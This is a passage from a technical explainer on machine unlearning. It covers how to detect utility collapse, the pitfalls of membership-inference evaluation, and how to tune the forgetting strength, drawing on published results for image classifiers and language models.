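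However, ME+GD does not closely imitate retraining. A model trained without the forgotten authors still gave answers whose word overlap with the correct ones was 0.41, because plausible guesses share many words with the truth. ME+GD's overlap was 0.04 after removing 10% of the data. Yuan and colleagues wanted this result because they consider made-up answers about a person risky in themselves.

The damage can also spread well beyond the data the retain term protects. Another test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 20 real people to forget and questions about 20 other people as the retain set. Gradient ascent lowered the model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 51% to 7%, and its score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 27%. With ME+GD, the scores were 49% and 70%.

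A more recent method was also fairly insensitive to its weight, but on a different kind of task. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) kept a model's ability in one field, such as mathematics or medicine, and tried to remove everything else. They pushed the model toward equal probabilities on text it had generated. As they varied the forgetting weight λ from 0.2 to 0.8, which corresponds to a β of 0.25 to 4, the smallest Llama model trained to retain mathematics solved between 41.2% and 42.7% of a set of school problems.

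At a more extreme setting, λ = 0.95 (β = 19), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.8% on medical tests, compared with 48.0% at λ = 0.2. This is a small drop for a 76-fold increase in β. But mathematics problems are easy to distinguish from most other text, so Sasaki and colleagues' task is more like class forgetting than random-sample forgetting. Their method is also meant to make the model lose general ability.

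None of these experiments removed randomly chosen passages of training text. A retrained model would probably predict such passages about as well as similar text it had never seen. Pushing the original model toward refusals or equal probabilities would then make it do worse on these passages than the retrained model, much as happens when randomly chosen images are given random labels.

### Repeated deletions

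Repeated small deletions can do more damage than one large deletion. Yuan and colleagues removed 1% of the invented-author data ten times in a row. With negative preference optimization, the model lost nearly all utility within a few rounds, although removing 10% at once had left it with a utility score of 0.56.

They traced the failure to the method's reference model. The strength of its push on a forgotten answer is

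2r^b / (1 + r^b)

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and b is a constant that they set to 0.1. At r = 1, the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. Once the answer is 10^20 times less likely, which is possible for a long answer, the push is only 2% as strong. If each new request uses the latest model as its reference, r returns to 1 and the push starts again at full strength, even if earlier requests have already damaged the model. Keeping the original model as the reference stabilized utility, but it also meant keeping a model that still contained the deleted information.

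ME+GD's utility stayed high throughout the repeated deletions. The best refusal-based method's utility stayed high only until the retain set became small, and it was almost zero after 90% of the data was removed. Adding unrelated examples to the retain set largely prevented that decline, so the shortage of retained data probably contributed to it.

Damage also accumulated in image classifiers. Muizz and colleagues used UnAct to remove five of CIFAR-20's classes one after another. Test accuracy on the retained classes began to fall after the third request and ended at 70.1%. SSD kept retained accuracy at 85.7%, but only by forgetting less. By the fifth request, its accuracy on the classes it was supposed to forget was above 50%.

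Neither experiment repeatedly removed random images. The formula for the best adapter in Almudévar and Ortega's method suggests that the shrinkage would compound if each request added another adapter on top of the previous ones. At β = 0.001, features would keep about 90% of their distance from the mean after 100 requests. If the code scales the losses differently, as their sweep may indicate, features would keep only 66% of their remaining distance with each request, or about 13% of the original distance after five. Training one new adapter on the original features for all the deleted images together would avoid this compounding.

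Repeated unlearning may also cause plasticity collapse, in which a network loses its ability to learn from further training. The network could still classify retained images correctly, so retain accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* addresses this failure.

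## How can a collapsed model be told from one that has forgotten?

A membership inference attack can't distinguish a collapsed model from one that has forgotten on its own, because a network that can no longer classify also gives the attacker no useful information. The table shows both attack scores and retain accuracy from Almudévar and Ortega's sweep after random-sample forgetting. An attack score of 50% is equivalent to random guessing.

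| Dataset and setting | β | Adapter depth | Attack score | Retain accuracy (training images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0001 | 0–2 | about 57.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.1 | 0–2 | about 50.0% | about 12–14% |
| Tiny ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.1 | 0 | 78.4% | 80.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.1 | 2 | 50.3% | 1.1% |

In the standard setting on Tiny ImageNet, a high β lowered the attack score from 81.7% to 49.3%. Almudévar and Ortega call the higher score "vulnerable" and the lower one "safe", and describe 50% as ideal. But accuracy on that dataset had already fallen by more than half at β = 0.01.

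The attack works because a network is usually more confident about images it trained on. Suppose a collapsed adapter gives every image the same features, so the network always answers 12% "cat", 9% "dog" and so on. Every cat then has the same loss, whether or not the network trained on it. Comparing cats with dogs doesn't help the attacker either, because a random forget set has nearly the same mix of classes as the test set. The forget set is therefore private, but only because the network's outputs no longer depend on the image it is given.

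Forget accuracy has the same weakness in class forgetting, where the target is zero. EMMN, whose accuracy collapsed in the earlier comparison, had 0.0% forget accuracy on all three datasets, but its accuracy on test images from the retained classes was 23.3% on CIFAR-10, 1.2% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

### The retrained model's attack score as the target

The target is the score that the same attack gets against the retrained model. Almudévar and Ortega's scores for random-sample forgetting show how far that score can be from 50%.

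| Dataset | Original model | Retrained model | EMMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 54.2% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 68.7% | 49.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.2% | 73.0% | 49.4% |

If the benchmark is 50%, EMMN is almost perfect and retraining fails badly on the two harder datasets. EMMN is 19 to 24 points off on those datasets if the benchmark is the retrained model instead.

Almudévar and Ortega use both standards. In their main comparison, they treat the attack score closest to the retrained model's as the most reliable target, but they use 50% in the sweep and in the test that added noise to the zero-shot method's stand-ins. The choice changes the conclusion of the noise test. On CIFAR-10, the highest noise level lowered the attack score from 55.3% to 48.2%, which they read as strong privacy, although the network had lost most of its accuracy. However, the gap from the retrained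 model's score grew from 1.1 to 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 and from 1.2 to 10.2 points on Tiny ImageNet.

Retrained models never saw the forgotten images, so it is odd that they score so far above 50%. Almudévar and Ortega attribute this to differences between training and test images, which could make forgotten images look more like retained ones. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Jia and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10, where the retrained model was almost equally accurate on forgotten and test images.

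Overfitting may contribute to the retrained scores. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, found that most attacks do better as the gap between training and test accuracy widens. One of the strongest attacks they tested scored 66.2% against a CIFAR-10 network with a gap of 11 points and 82.0% against a CIFAR-100 network with a gap of 38. Almudévar and Ortega's original networks had gaps of about 7, 26 and 40 points, in the same order as the retrained scores. But overfitting to the retained images would raise the score only if the attack used those images, for instance to set its threshold.

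SISA unlearns exactly, yet it scored 49.9% on Tiny ImageNet, 23 points below the retrained model. This is probably because combining several networks' predictions changes the confidence patterns that the attack relies on. A gap from the retrained score is therefore informative only when both models have the same design and face the same attack.

The distance from the retrained model can also mislead if its sign is ignored. On CIFAR-10, the original model, which has forgotten nothing, is 3.8 points above the retrained one, and EMMN, which has totally collapsed, is 4.1 points below it, so their absolute distances are about equal. On CIFAR-100, the original model is only 1.8 points above, with a standard deviation of about one point between runs, so the attack can detect a collapse there much more easily than a failure to forget.

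Some summary measures build in the 50% target. Cadet and colleagues define

indiscernibility = 1 − |2 · (attack accuracy) − 1|

which reaches its maximum of 1 at an attack accuracy of 50%. With Almudévar and Ortega's Tiny ImageNet scores, the retrained model would get 0.54 and EMMN 0.99. The formula suits Cadet and colleagues' own attack better, because that attack compares forgotten images directly with unseen ones, and a retrained model should score close to 50% on it.

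The choice of attack can even reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods. Chen and colleagues compared SalUn and SFR-on on CIFAR-100 by how closely an attack's accuracy on each unlearned model matched its accuracy on the retrained model. SFR-on came closer under most of the stronger attacks when the forget set was 5% or 10% of the data, and SalUn did when it was 50%, but some attacks gave the opposite order. Before relying on an attack, an engineer should check that it can distinguish the original model from the retrained one, because Merlin, one of the attacks they tested, did no better than guessing at this when the forget set was random.

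### What the other checks catch

| Check | Sign of trouble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on retained training images | Far below the retrained model, or near chance | Damage to predictions on new images |
| Accuracy on test images | Far below the retrained model, or near chance | Loss of what the model had memorized |
| Accuracy on forgotten images | Above or below the retrained model's | Traces that don't change the label |
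| Cross-entropy to the retrained model | Well above the original model's value | Damage to a few images |
| Spread of predicted labels | One label dominates | Labels swapped between classes |
| Accuracy by class and near the forget set | A large drop in one group | Damage in groups nobody examined |

Accuracy is easier to compare across datasets if chance level counts as zero and the retrained model as one:

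relative utility = (accuracy − 1/C) / (retrained model's accuracy − 1/C)

On this scale, a retain accuracy of 13% on CIFAR-10 becomes 0.03, and 5.7% on Tiny ImageNet becomes 0.05. The CIFAR-10 model is therefore slightly closer to random guessing, even though its raw accuracy is more than twice as high.

Cross-entropy compares whole sets of probabilities instead of only the top label. If the retrained model gives class c a probability p(c) and the unlearned model gives it q(c), then

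cross-entropy = −average over test images of the sum over classes of p(c) · ln q(c)

A model that gives all C classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of ln C, which is 2.3 on CIFAR-10, 4.6 on CIFAR-100 and 5.3 on Tiny ImageNet. A loss near ln C suggests that the model has become uninformative, while a much higher one, such as EMMN's 11.50 on CIFAR-10, comes from confident predictions that disagree with the target.

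Zero is an unrealistic target for this measure because two networks trained separately disagree about many test images. Almudévar and Ortega's original network already had a cross-entropy of 1.72 on Tiny ImageNet. They list 0.00 for the retrained model, although the formula would give that model's own uncertainty. They may have subtracted this amount, in which case a model that assigns equal probability to every class would score somewhat below ln C.

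Counting how often a model predicts each label helps identify the kind of collapse. A ten-class model with 10% accuracy on a balanced test set might give every image the same label or choose labels at random. One label gets all the predictions in the first case, while each label gets about 10% of them in the second. If features shrink toward their mean, as the derivation for Almudévar and Ortega's losses predicts, one label should dominate. They report accuracies but not predicted labels, so their published results can't confirm that this happened in the sweep.

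Averages over the whole retain set can hide local damage, as Dolgova and Stich found with the remaining couch images. Images that the network has memorized are also vulnerable. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, looked for CIFAR-10 images that a strong attack could confidently recognize as training data, then measured accuracy on those that stayed in the retain set.

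| Method | All retained images | Retained vulnerable images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 99.8% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 94.8% | 45.1% | 88.4% |
| SCRUB | 97.6% | 70.1% | 89.6% |
| Gradient ascent, then training on the retain set | 94.4% | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| NegGrad+ | 96.9% | 81.0% | 85.7% |

NegGrad+ applies gradient ascent to the forget set while training on the retain set. None of the four models collapsed, and the test accuracy of ℓ1-sparse and SCRUB was within about two points of the retrained model's. But on average they classified only 64.7% of the vulnerable retained images correctly.

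### Reading three models

The next table applies the checks to three models that unlearned a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The numbers are illustrative, but the attack scores for B, C and the retrained model match Almudévar and Ortega's results.

| Check | Retrained | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on retained training images | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 13% |
| Accuracy on test images | 94% | 93% | 94% | 12% |
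| Accuracy on forgotten images | 94% | 95% | 100% | 12% |
| Cross-entropy to the retrained model | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 2.2 |
| Share of the most common predicted label | 10.5% | 11% | 10.5% | 90% |
| Lowest accuracy in any class (test images) | 87% | 85% | 87% | 0% |
| Attack score | 54.2% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 50.0% |

Model C has the best attack score by the 50% standard, but every other row shows that it has collapsed. Its accuracy is close to the 10% chance level, and it predicts the same label 90% of the time. Its cross-entropy of 2.2 is near ln 10, so the model spreads its probability almost evenly and chooses one label by a small margin.

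Model B works well but hasn't forgotten. It still correctly classifies every image it was supposed to forget, as it did before unlearning, whereas the retrained model misses 6% of them. Its attack score is also higher than the retrained model's. B would have looked like the best of the three if judged by retain accuracy alone.

Model A is the healthy one, because it is within two points of the retrained model on every accuracy and within one point on the attack. Before accepting it, an engineer should still check the retained images most similar to the forgotten ones, because the model could perform badly on a group of images within a class even though its lowest class accuracy is 85%.

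A drop in training accuracy, such as SCRUB's on Tiny ImageNet, should be compared with test accuracy before it is called a collapse. A fourth model that scored 93% on both retained training images and test images would have lost some memorized detail but kept its general ability.

### Attacks that treat each image separately

The attacks in many unlearning studies are weak because they apply one rule to all images. Suppose a network gives an ordinary airplane a probability of 99% whether or not it trained on that image. It gives an unusual cat 80% if it trained on the cat and then unlearned it, and 40% if it never trained on it. A single threshold of 90% labels the airplane as training data and the cat as new either way. A threshold of 60% for that cat would show whether the network had once trained on it.

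Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built an attack on this principle, called U-LiRA. For each image, the attacker trains many "shadow" models that imitate the target. Some train on the image and then unlearn it, and others never train on it. The attacker records the log-odds of the correct label, ln(p/(1 − p)), in each group and fits a bell curve to each. If f_u and f_n are the heights of the "unlearned" and "never seen" curves at the target model's log-odds, then

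probability that the image was unlearned = f_u / (f_u + f_n)

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images. They ran every unlearning method on 40 forget sets per network, each with 200 images from one class, which gave 10,240 runs per method. Half of the resulting models served as shadow models and the other half as targets.

Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best single-rule attack were both more than 78% accurate. After unlearning with SCRUB or ℓ1-sparse, the single-rule attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which by itself would suggest that unlearning had almost completely succeeded. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the single-rule attack beat guessing by 5 points, U-LiRA would beat it by 10 to 15. The networks averaged only 73% accuracy on test images, partly because they were trained on half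 the data. Such overfitted networks are probably easier to attack, but the comparison is still fair because both attacks were tested on the same networks.

Unlearning can also worsen privacy for people who never asked for deletion. In tests with U-LiRA, nearly 70% of the retained images in the tested class became easier to identify as training data after unlearning with NegGrad+. Hayes and colleagues suggest that further training on the retain set makes the network overfit those images.

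Excessive forgetting can also raise an attack score. In a test on the language model PaLM 2, Hayes and colleagues tried to remove 100 memorized strings of random characters by training further on other data. The attack was least accurate after two passes through the data, but by the tenth pass it worked as well as before unlearning, because the strings' losses had become so large that they stood out. An attacker can use this signal when the damage is confined to the forget set, but it disappears when the damage spreads to all data, as in utility collapse.

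Naderloui and colleagues separated two questions that U-LiRA combines. Their privacy attack tests whether an unlearned model once trained on an image. Their efficacy attack tests whether an output comes from a model that unlearned the image or from one trained without it. The separation matters because they found that unlearned and retrained models can behave differently even on images neither trained on.

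The evaluation used 90 shadow models and a forget set of 600 vulnerable images and 600 that attacks rarely recognize. It measured privacy only on the vulnerable images and averaged the results over ten runs on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Accuracy of the privacy attack | Accuracy of the efficacy attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 54.4% | 81.1% |
| SCRUB | 65.5% | 67.4% |

ℓ1-sparse protects the forgotten images better, but its outputs are easier to distinguish from a retrained model's. This fits its poor accuracy on the vulnerable images it was supposed to keep. Someone who ran only the privacy attack would prefer ℓ1-sparse and miss that cost.

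A total collapse would produce the same pattern in an extreme form. The privacy attack compares forgotten and unseen images through the same unlearned model, so if that model gave every image the same output, even a per-sample attack would do no better than chance. The efficacy attack should become almost perfect, because a retrained model classifies most images correctly and a collapsed one doesn't. Accuracy therefore still needs to be checked, even with stronger privacy attacks.

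Much of the improvement over U-LiRA came from testing more vulnerable images. The researchers allowed each attack to wrongly flag 1% of unseen images as forgotten, then measured the share of forgotten images it correctly identified. For SCRUB, U-LiRA identified 1.13% of randomly chosen images from one class. On the vulnerable images, it identified 8.6%, and the new attack identified 11.8%. Both attacks require training at least dozens of models, so they are better suited to validating a method once than to checking every deletion request.

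### Combining the checks into one score

A single score is convenient for comparing settings, but it can let good forgetting compensate for ruined accuracy. The organizers of an unlearning competition at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference limited this by multiplying:

score = F · (retain accuracy / retrained model's retain accuracy) · (test accuracy / retrained model's test accuracy)

F measures the quality of forgetting. A collapsed Tiny ImageNet model with 0.5% accuracy has 0.5% of the retrained model's retain accuracy and about 0.8% of its test accuracy. The score multiplies F by these two ratios, so if F is at most 1, the collapsed model scores no more than about 0.00004.

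Averaging the three factors gives weaker protection than multiplying them. One model might forget nothing (F = 0) and keep all its accuracy, while another forgets perfectly (F = 1) and loses half its accuracy on both sets. The factors average 0.67 for both models, but their products are 0 and 0.25. Averaging the gaps between an unlearned model and the retrained one has a similar weakness. If retain accuracy is 40 points too low and three other measures match exactly, the average gap is only 10 points. The product can still miss local damage, however, because it uses overall accuracies.

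Subtracting one score from another causes another problem. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, rank unlearning methods by the average score on retained concepts minus the average score on forgotten ones. They tested nine methods on two models that answer questions about images and text, using 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. The models had learned about these in their original training, so there was no retrained model to compare with.

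Chew and colleagues found that many badly tuned runs lost as much performance on the retained concepts as on the ones to be forgotten. Some methods came close to this even at their best settings. The table averages the study's six test scores for one of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | Forgotten concepts | Retained concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6 | 56.8 | −3.8 |
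| Gradient ascent | 36.2 | 36.3 | 0.0 |
| Negative preference optimization | 44.1 | 44.0 | −0.1 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained data | 1.7 | 62.6 | 60.9 |

A model that answered every question wrongly would also have a difference of zero, so it would rank above the original. Chew and colleagues also plotted the two losses against each other, which makes indiscriminate forgetting visible.

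Averages can mislead even for the method that clearly performed best. Its average score on retained concepts rose by almost six points, helped by the extra training on similar questions, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images of those concepts fell from 72.3% to 48.5%.

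## How should the strength be chosen, and does a safe setting still forget?

For random-sample forgetting, Almudévar and Ortega advise keeping β at or below 0.001, or using a linear adapter in the zero-shot setting. Either choice protects retain accuracy much better than a high β with a deep adapter, but a safe setting may forget very little. At β = 0.001 in the standard setting, the adapter closed 8% of the gap between the original and retrained models' membership inference scores on CIFAR-10 and 58% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it moved the score slightly away from the retrained model's.

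### How much the recommended setting forgets

These percentages come from a simple formula applied to the attack scores in Almudévar and Ortega's main comparison:

share of the gap closed = (original score − unlearned score) / (original score − retrained score)

The table gives each attack score, with the share of the gap closed in brackets. A share of 0% means the attack works as well as it did before unlearning, and 100% means it works as well as it does against the retrained model. The target is still the retrained model's score, not 50%. Fine-tuning here means ten more passes over the retain set, with no forget term.

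| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| Retrained | 54.2% | 68.7% | 73.0% |
| Adapter, standard, β = 0.001 | 57.7% (8%) | 70.9% (none) | 75.6% (58%) |
| Adapter, zero-shot, β = 0.001 | 55.2% (74%) | 70.3% (11%) | 74.3% (79%) |
| Fine-tuning | 54.4% (95%) | 64.1% (overshoots) | 71.3% (overshoots) |

The CIFAR-100 shares mean little, because the gap there is not much larger than the variation between runs.

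The zero-shot adapter closed more of the gap on every dataset, although it never used the retained images. It also did slightly more damage. Its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet's retained training images was 98.5%, or about 1,350 errors among 90,000 images. That damage may partly explain its lower attack score, since attack scores and retain accuracy also fell together in the noise test.

Fine-tuning came closer to the retrained model's attack score than the standard adapter did on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and it has no forgetting weight to set. Its accuracy on the retained training images was between 97.8% and 98.5%, about two points below the standard adapter's.

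Almudévar and Ortega chose β = 0.001 using a different measure, the cross-entropy to the retrained model on test images. On CIFAR-10, the standard adapter lowered this from the original model's 0.48 to 0.14. The drop may not mean that the adapter came much closer to retraining, because a network can lower its cross-entropy just by becoming less confident. If the retrained model is sure that an image shows a dog and the other network gives "dog" a probability of 1%, the cross-entropy for that image is 4.6. Raising the probability to 5% lowers it to 3.0, though the network may still pick the wrong label.

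Shrinking all features toward their mean has this effect. It also leaves the images in roughly the same order of confidence, so an attack that looks for unusually confident predictions still works. This could explain why the adapter came much closer to the retrained model by one measure but hardly moved by the other. At β = 0.001, the formula for the best adapter gives a shrinkage of 0.1%, which is far too small to lower the cross-entropy that much. The mismatch also fits the earlier suggestion that the code scales the two losses differently.

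### Why no value of β may be good enough

A model retrained without a random 10% of CIFAR-10 correctly classifies all the retained images and about 94% of the forgotten ones. The adapter has to reproduce this difference from the features alone, but forgotten and retained images have the same feature distribution. A linear map of 512 features can't pick out 5,000 randomly chosen images among 50,000, so the adapter's accuracy on the two sets should be almost the same at every β.

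If the adapter keeps 100% accuracy on the retained images, it should also keep about 100% on the forgotten ones, six points above the target. If a higher β lowers forget accuracy to 94%, retain accuracy should also fall to about 94%, so the adapter would misclassify about 2,700 retained images. This is an inference from the method's design, and Almudévar and Ortega don't report forget accuracy for random samples. If it is right, the low share on CIFAR-10 is not a tuning error, and raising β slightly would not fix it.

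The conflict is much weaker in class forgetting. At β = 0.001, the standard adapter's accuracy on test images of the forgotten classes was 1.9% on CIFAR-10, 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 0.6% on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy on the retained classes stayed within about one point of the retrained model's. A β of 0.0001 was too low, since the adapter still recognized about 45% of the forgotten classes' images on Tiny ImageNet.

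The other half of the advice, to use a linear adapter in the zero-shot setting, has weak support. On Tiny ImageNet, the linear adapter at β = 0.1 had a retain accuracy of 80.1% and an attack score of 78.4%, compared with 98.5% and 74.3% for the default zero-shot adapter, which has one hidden layer and uses β = 0.001. The two attack scores are not strictly comparable, because Almudévar and Ortega label one as the area under a curve and the other as an accuracy. But the linear adapter's retain accuracy is clearly lower, and neither measure favors it at high β. On CIFAR-100, it still had an attack score of 73.7% at β = 0.01.

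Even a perfect attack score would describe only the adapter's outputs, because the unchanged encoder still carries information about the forgotten images. Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the couch images from CIFAR-100, then trained a small network on the original model's features for 1,000 retained images. It recognized 98.5% of the deleted couches, although it had never trained on them. Small networks trained on the same retained images without those features recognized between 43% and 48%, and the fully retrained model recognized 47.4%.

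### A tuning procedure

None of the sources discussed here gives a complete method for tuning β for random-sample forgetting. The procedure below combines steps researchers have used with others inferred from the results above.

1. Put both losses on one scale. This step is an inference. An engineer can test the code with two artificial adapters, one that leaves every feature unchanged and one that maps every image to the mean feature vector. For a random forget set, switching from the first to the second should raise the retain loss by about as much as it lowers the forget loss. If one change is about 512 times the other, the code probably has the scaling mismatch suggested earlier.

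2. Sweep β on a logarithmic grid, separately for each dataset and network. Almudévar and Ortega did this in steps of ten. Values from another method are no guide: Dolgova and Stich used β = 2 in a loss built from cross-entropies, two thousand times the adapter's default, and kept 99.4% retain accuracy.

3. Set a floor on retain accuracy before looking at the forgetting scores. Dolgova and Stich required 90% on all retained training images. For random-sample forgetting, a stricter floor such as 99% makes more sense, because the retrained model scores 100% and a 90% floor would accept 4,500 errors on CIFAR-10. A second floor for each class would catch local damage. Both of these changes are inferences.

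4. Refine between the last safe value and the first failing one. This is also an inference, since the published sweep stops at steps of ten. If 0.001 is safe and 0.01 fails, the next value to try is their geometric mean, about 0.0032. Three such halvings locate the limit to within a factor of about 1.3.

5. Repeat the chosen setting with several random seeds. Almudévar and Ortega and Dolgova and Stich both averaged over five runs. The floor should apply to the worst run and not to the average, because an organization will deploy only one model.

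6. Confirm the result on images that played no part in the choice. In Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, the researchers selected every unlearning method on validation data, with a limit on how much utility it could lose relative to retraining. They opened the official test set only afterwards.

The strongest evidence for a separate sweep on each dataset comes from Muizz and colleagues, who picked the best setting for two of their three datasets and applied it to the third. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) ended up to 32.4 points from the retrained model, compared with about half a point or less at its best settings. A label-free variant ended 93.7 points away on CIFAR-10, so it forgot practically nothing. UnAct stayed within 3.5 points. These tests covered class forgetting, but there is no obvious reason why a loss weight such as β would transfer between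 datasets better than SSD's threshold.

The sixth step is easy to neglect. Muizz and colleagues chose their settings on the same test images they used for their results, and they note that a practitioner should use a separate validation set. Almudévar and Ortega also judged β = 0.001 on test images. They tried only four values of β, so this probably made little difference to their accuracies, but a fine search over dozens of settings is more likely to turn up one that scores well on the test images by chance.

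### Selection without a retrained model

A model retrained without the data to be forgotten would show how much to forget, but anyone who has one no longer needs to unlearn. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *OpenUnlearning* when they compared eight unlearning methods for language models. They ran 27 tuning trials for each method and chose among the trials only by utility and by how much the model still remembered. They left out privacy scores because these require a retrained model and a separate set of similar data.

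Dolgova and Stich also chose settings without retraining. They kept the settings with at least 90% accuracy on all retained images and at least 70% on the retained images of the partly deleted class. Among these, they chose the one with the lowest accuracy on the forget set. If no setting met both minimums, they chose the one with the highest retain accuracy. They justify the minimums by noting that large networks usually fit the retained data well both before and after retraining.

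The rule did not lead to excessive forgetting on the couches. With half of the couch images deleted, the models produced by the six standard methods still recognized 67% to 79% of the deleted images, well above the retrained model's 47.4%. But the floors are low enough to allow serious local damage, and the reported gradient-ascent model falls slightly below the 70% floor, with 66.6% on the retained couches.

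On a random forget set, the same rule would favor a setting that forgets too much. Suppose one setting gives 99% retain accuracy and 94% forget accuracy on CIFAR-10, and another gives 91% and 85%. Both pass the 90% floor, so the rule picks the second for its lower forget accuracy, even though the first is close to what retraining would give.

Dorna and colleagues' results show that low memory of the forget set can be misleading. They scored forgetting from 0 to 1, and the retrained model got 0.31 because it could still guess some answers. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained data scored 0.97, the highest of all the methods, and kept a utility score of 0.79. But its privacy score was 0.003, against 1.00 for the retrained model, because it behaved so differently on the forgotten data from a model that had never seen them. SimNPO, the best method overall, had a forgetting score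 of 0.32, almost the same as the retrained model's.

For class forgetting, Muizz and colleagues use a better-justified rule. They keep only the settings with zero accuracy on the forgotten class and choose the one with the highest retain accuracy. In eight of nine cases, this rule picked the same setting as a comparison with the retrained model. In the ninth, the rule's setting was 0.11 points from the retrained model, while the setting picked by comparison was 0.08 points away.

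The rule works because in class forgetting the target for forget accuracy is known to be zero. But the rule checks only the predictions. Muizz and colleagues also tested a trivial edit that stops the network from giving the forgotten class's label and changes nothing else. This edit came within 0.1 to 0.3 points of the retrained model by the same measure.

The rule does not work for forgetting random samples, because the target forget accuracy is then close to ordinary test accuracy. No reasonable setting brings forget accuracy to zero, and an engineer who relaxed the rule to "the lowest forget accuracy" could select a collapsed model.

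Held-out images can provide the missing target, since a retrained model should perform similarly on them and on the forgotten images. An engineer can compare the unlearned model's average loss on the forget set with its average loss on a validation set that has the same mix of classes. The best β is the one that brings the two losses closest together among the values that pass the retain floor. The floor must be applied first because a collapsed model also has equal losses on both sets. If no safe value brings the losses close, as expected for the linear adapter because of the overlap of features, the engineer needs another method or a full retraining.

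Matching a retrained model's averages does not prove that a model has forgotten. Vahedifar and colleagues used SalUn to remove individual CIFAR-100 images, and the unlearned model correctly labeled 74.9% of them, compared with 69.5% for the retrained model. But an attack that examines each image separately distinguished the two models with a score of 89.45, where 50 would mean they were indistinguishable.

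They also report the reverse case, in which their own method had a forget accuracy of 95.6% and an attack score of only 55.1. That score is too low to trust. An attack that only checked whether the model labels a forgotten image correctly would score about 63, because the retrained model is right so much less often. The attack also used just 16 shadow models, so its estimates are rough. This result is therefore weak evidence that a large accuracy gap is harmless, though the SalUn result is still a good reason not to rely on forget accuracy alone.

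### Changing the strength during or after training

A fixed strength has to be safe for the whole run, but some methods lower the strength as training proceeds. In Jia and colleagues' ℓ1-sparse unlearning (2023), shrinking the weight penalty during the run recovered more than half of the test accuracy lost under a constant penalty on CIFAR-10. This schedule lets the early steps remove weights and the later steps restore accuracy.

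The same schedule may not work for β in Almudévar and Ortega's method. If β falls to zero and training continues until it converges, the retain loss alone determines the result, and a linear adapter again leaves every feature unchanged. This would undo both the damage and the forgetting. A schedule can help only if the forgetting lasts through the later repair, or if training stops before the repair is complete.

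SCRUB (2023) has an optional step called rewinding, which chooses the strength after training. The engineer saves a checkpoint after every pass and, at the end, measures the model's error on validation images of the same kind as the forget set. SCRUB then goes back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that validation error. Rewinding requires storage for the checkpoints, but no retrained model or additional training.

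Almudévar and Ortega switched rewinding off in all their SCRUB runs, including the one that ended at 54.5% retain accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. An earlier checkpoint might have done better, but rewinding would have kept the final one if the network made as many errors on forgotten images as on validation images. Rewinding guards against forgetting too much relative to unseen images, so it still needs a separate minimum for retain accuracy.

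A third approach mixes the weights of existing models. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed it for language models and found that the training loss is a poor guide to strength. The loss fell steadily during unlearning, while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse.

The faster version starts with the original model and two unlearned models, which need to differ only in their random seeds. It searches for the best mixture of the original and the better unlearned model, halving the search interval at each step, then mixes the result with the other unlearned model in the same way. This takes six to eight mixtures. Training one of the smaller models took between 10 and 37 minutes, but testing a mixture on a single measure took less than ten seconds.

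With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a benchmark of fictional authors, seven tuning runs of gradient ascent with a retain term took 4.77 GPU-hours. Two runs plus the search took 1.46 GPU-hours, less than a third as much. The combined score for forgetting and retention also rose from 6.23 to 7.19. For the strongest method, the score rose less, from 8.06 to 8.23. On two other benchmarks, where there was no quick measure, the search still saved about 60% of the computation.

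Yang and colleagues used one of the benchmark's measures to guide both the tuning and the search, and that measure counts toward the combined score. The higher scores may therefore partly reflect selection on the test, but the time savings don't depend on this. Mixing made some models easier to retrain on the forgotten material and others harder.

They did not test image classifiers, but the formula for the best adapter suggests that mixing should work especially well for Almudévar and Ortega's method. Suppose that f is the best adapter for random-sample forgetting at some β, and mix it with the original features:

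f_t(z) = (1 − t) z + t f(z)

With f(z) = (z + βμ)/(1 + β), where μ is the mean of all features, this becomes

f_t(z) = z − t · β/(1 + β) · (z − μ)

Mixing in the best adapter for weight β at a fraction t gives exactly the best adapter for a smaller weight, β′ = tβ/(1 + β − tβ). An adapter trained at β = 0.1 and mixed in at t = 0.01 should therefore behave like one trained at about 0.0009, so one training run could replace the whole sweep over β.

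The test would also take little compute. Because the final layer computes weighted sums, the scores mix in the same proportion as the features. An engineer could therefore save the scores of the original and collapsed models once, then try hundreds of values of t without running either network again. This shortcut doesn't apply to class forgetting, where a higher β moves the forgotten class much further than the retained ones. It also doesn't remove the conflict between retain and forget accuracy, because mixing only selects a point on the same line.

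### The cost of tuning and the cost of retraining

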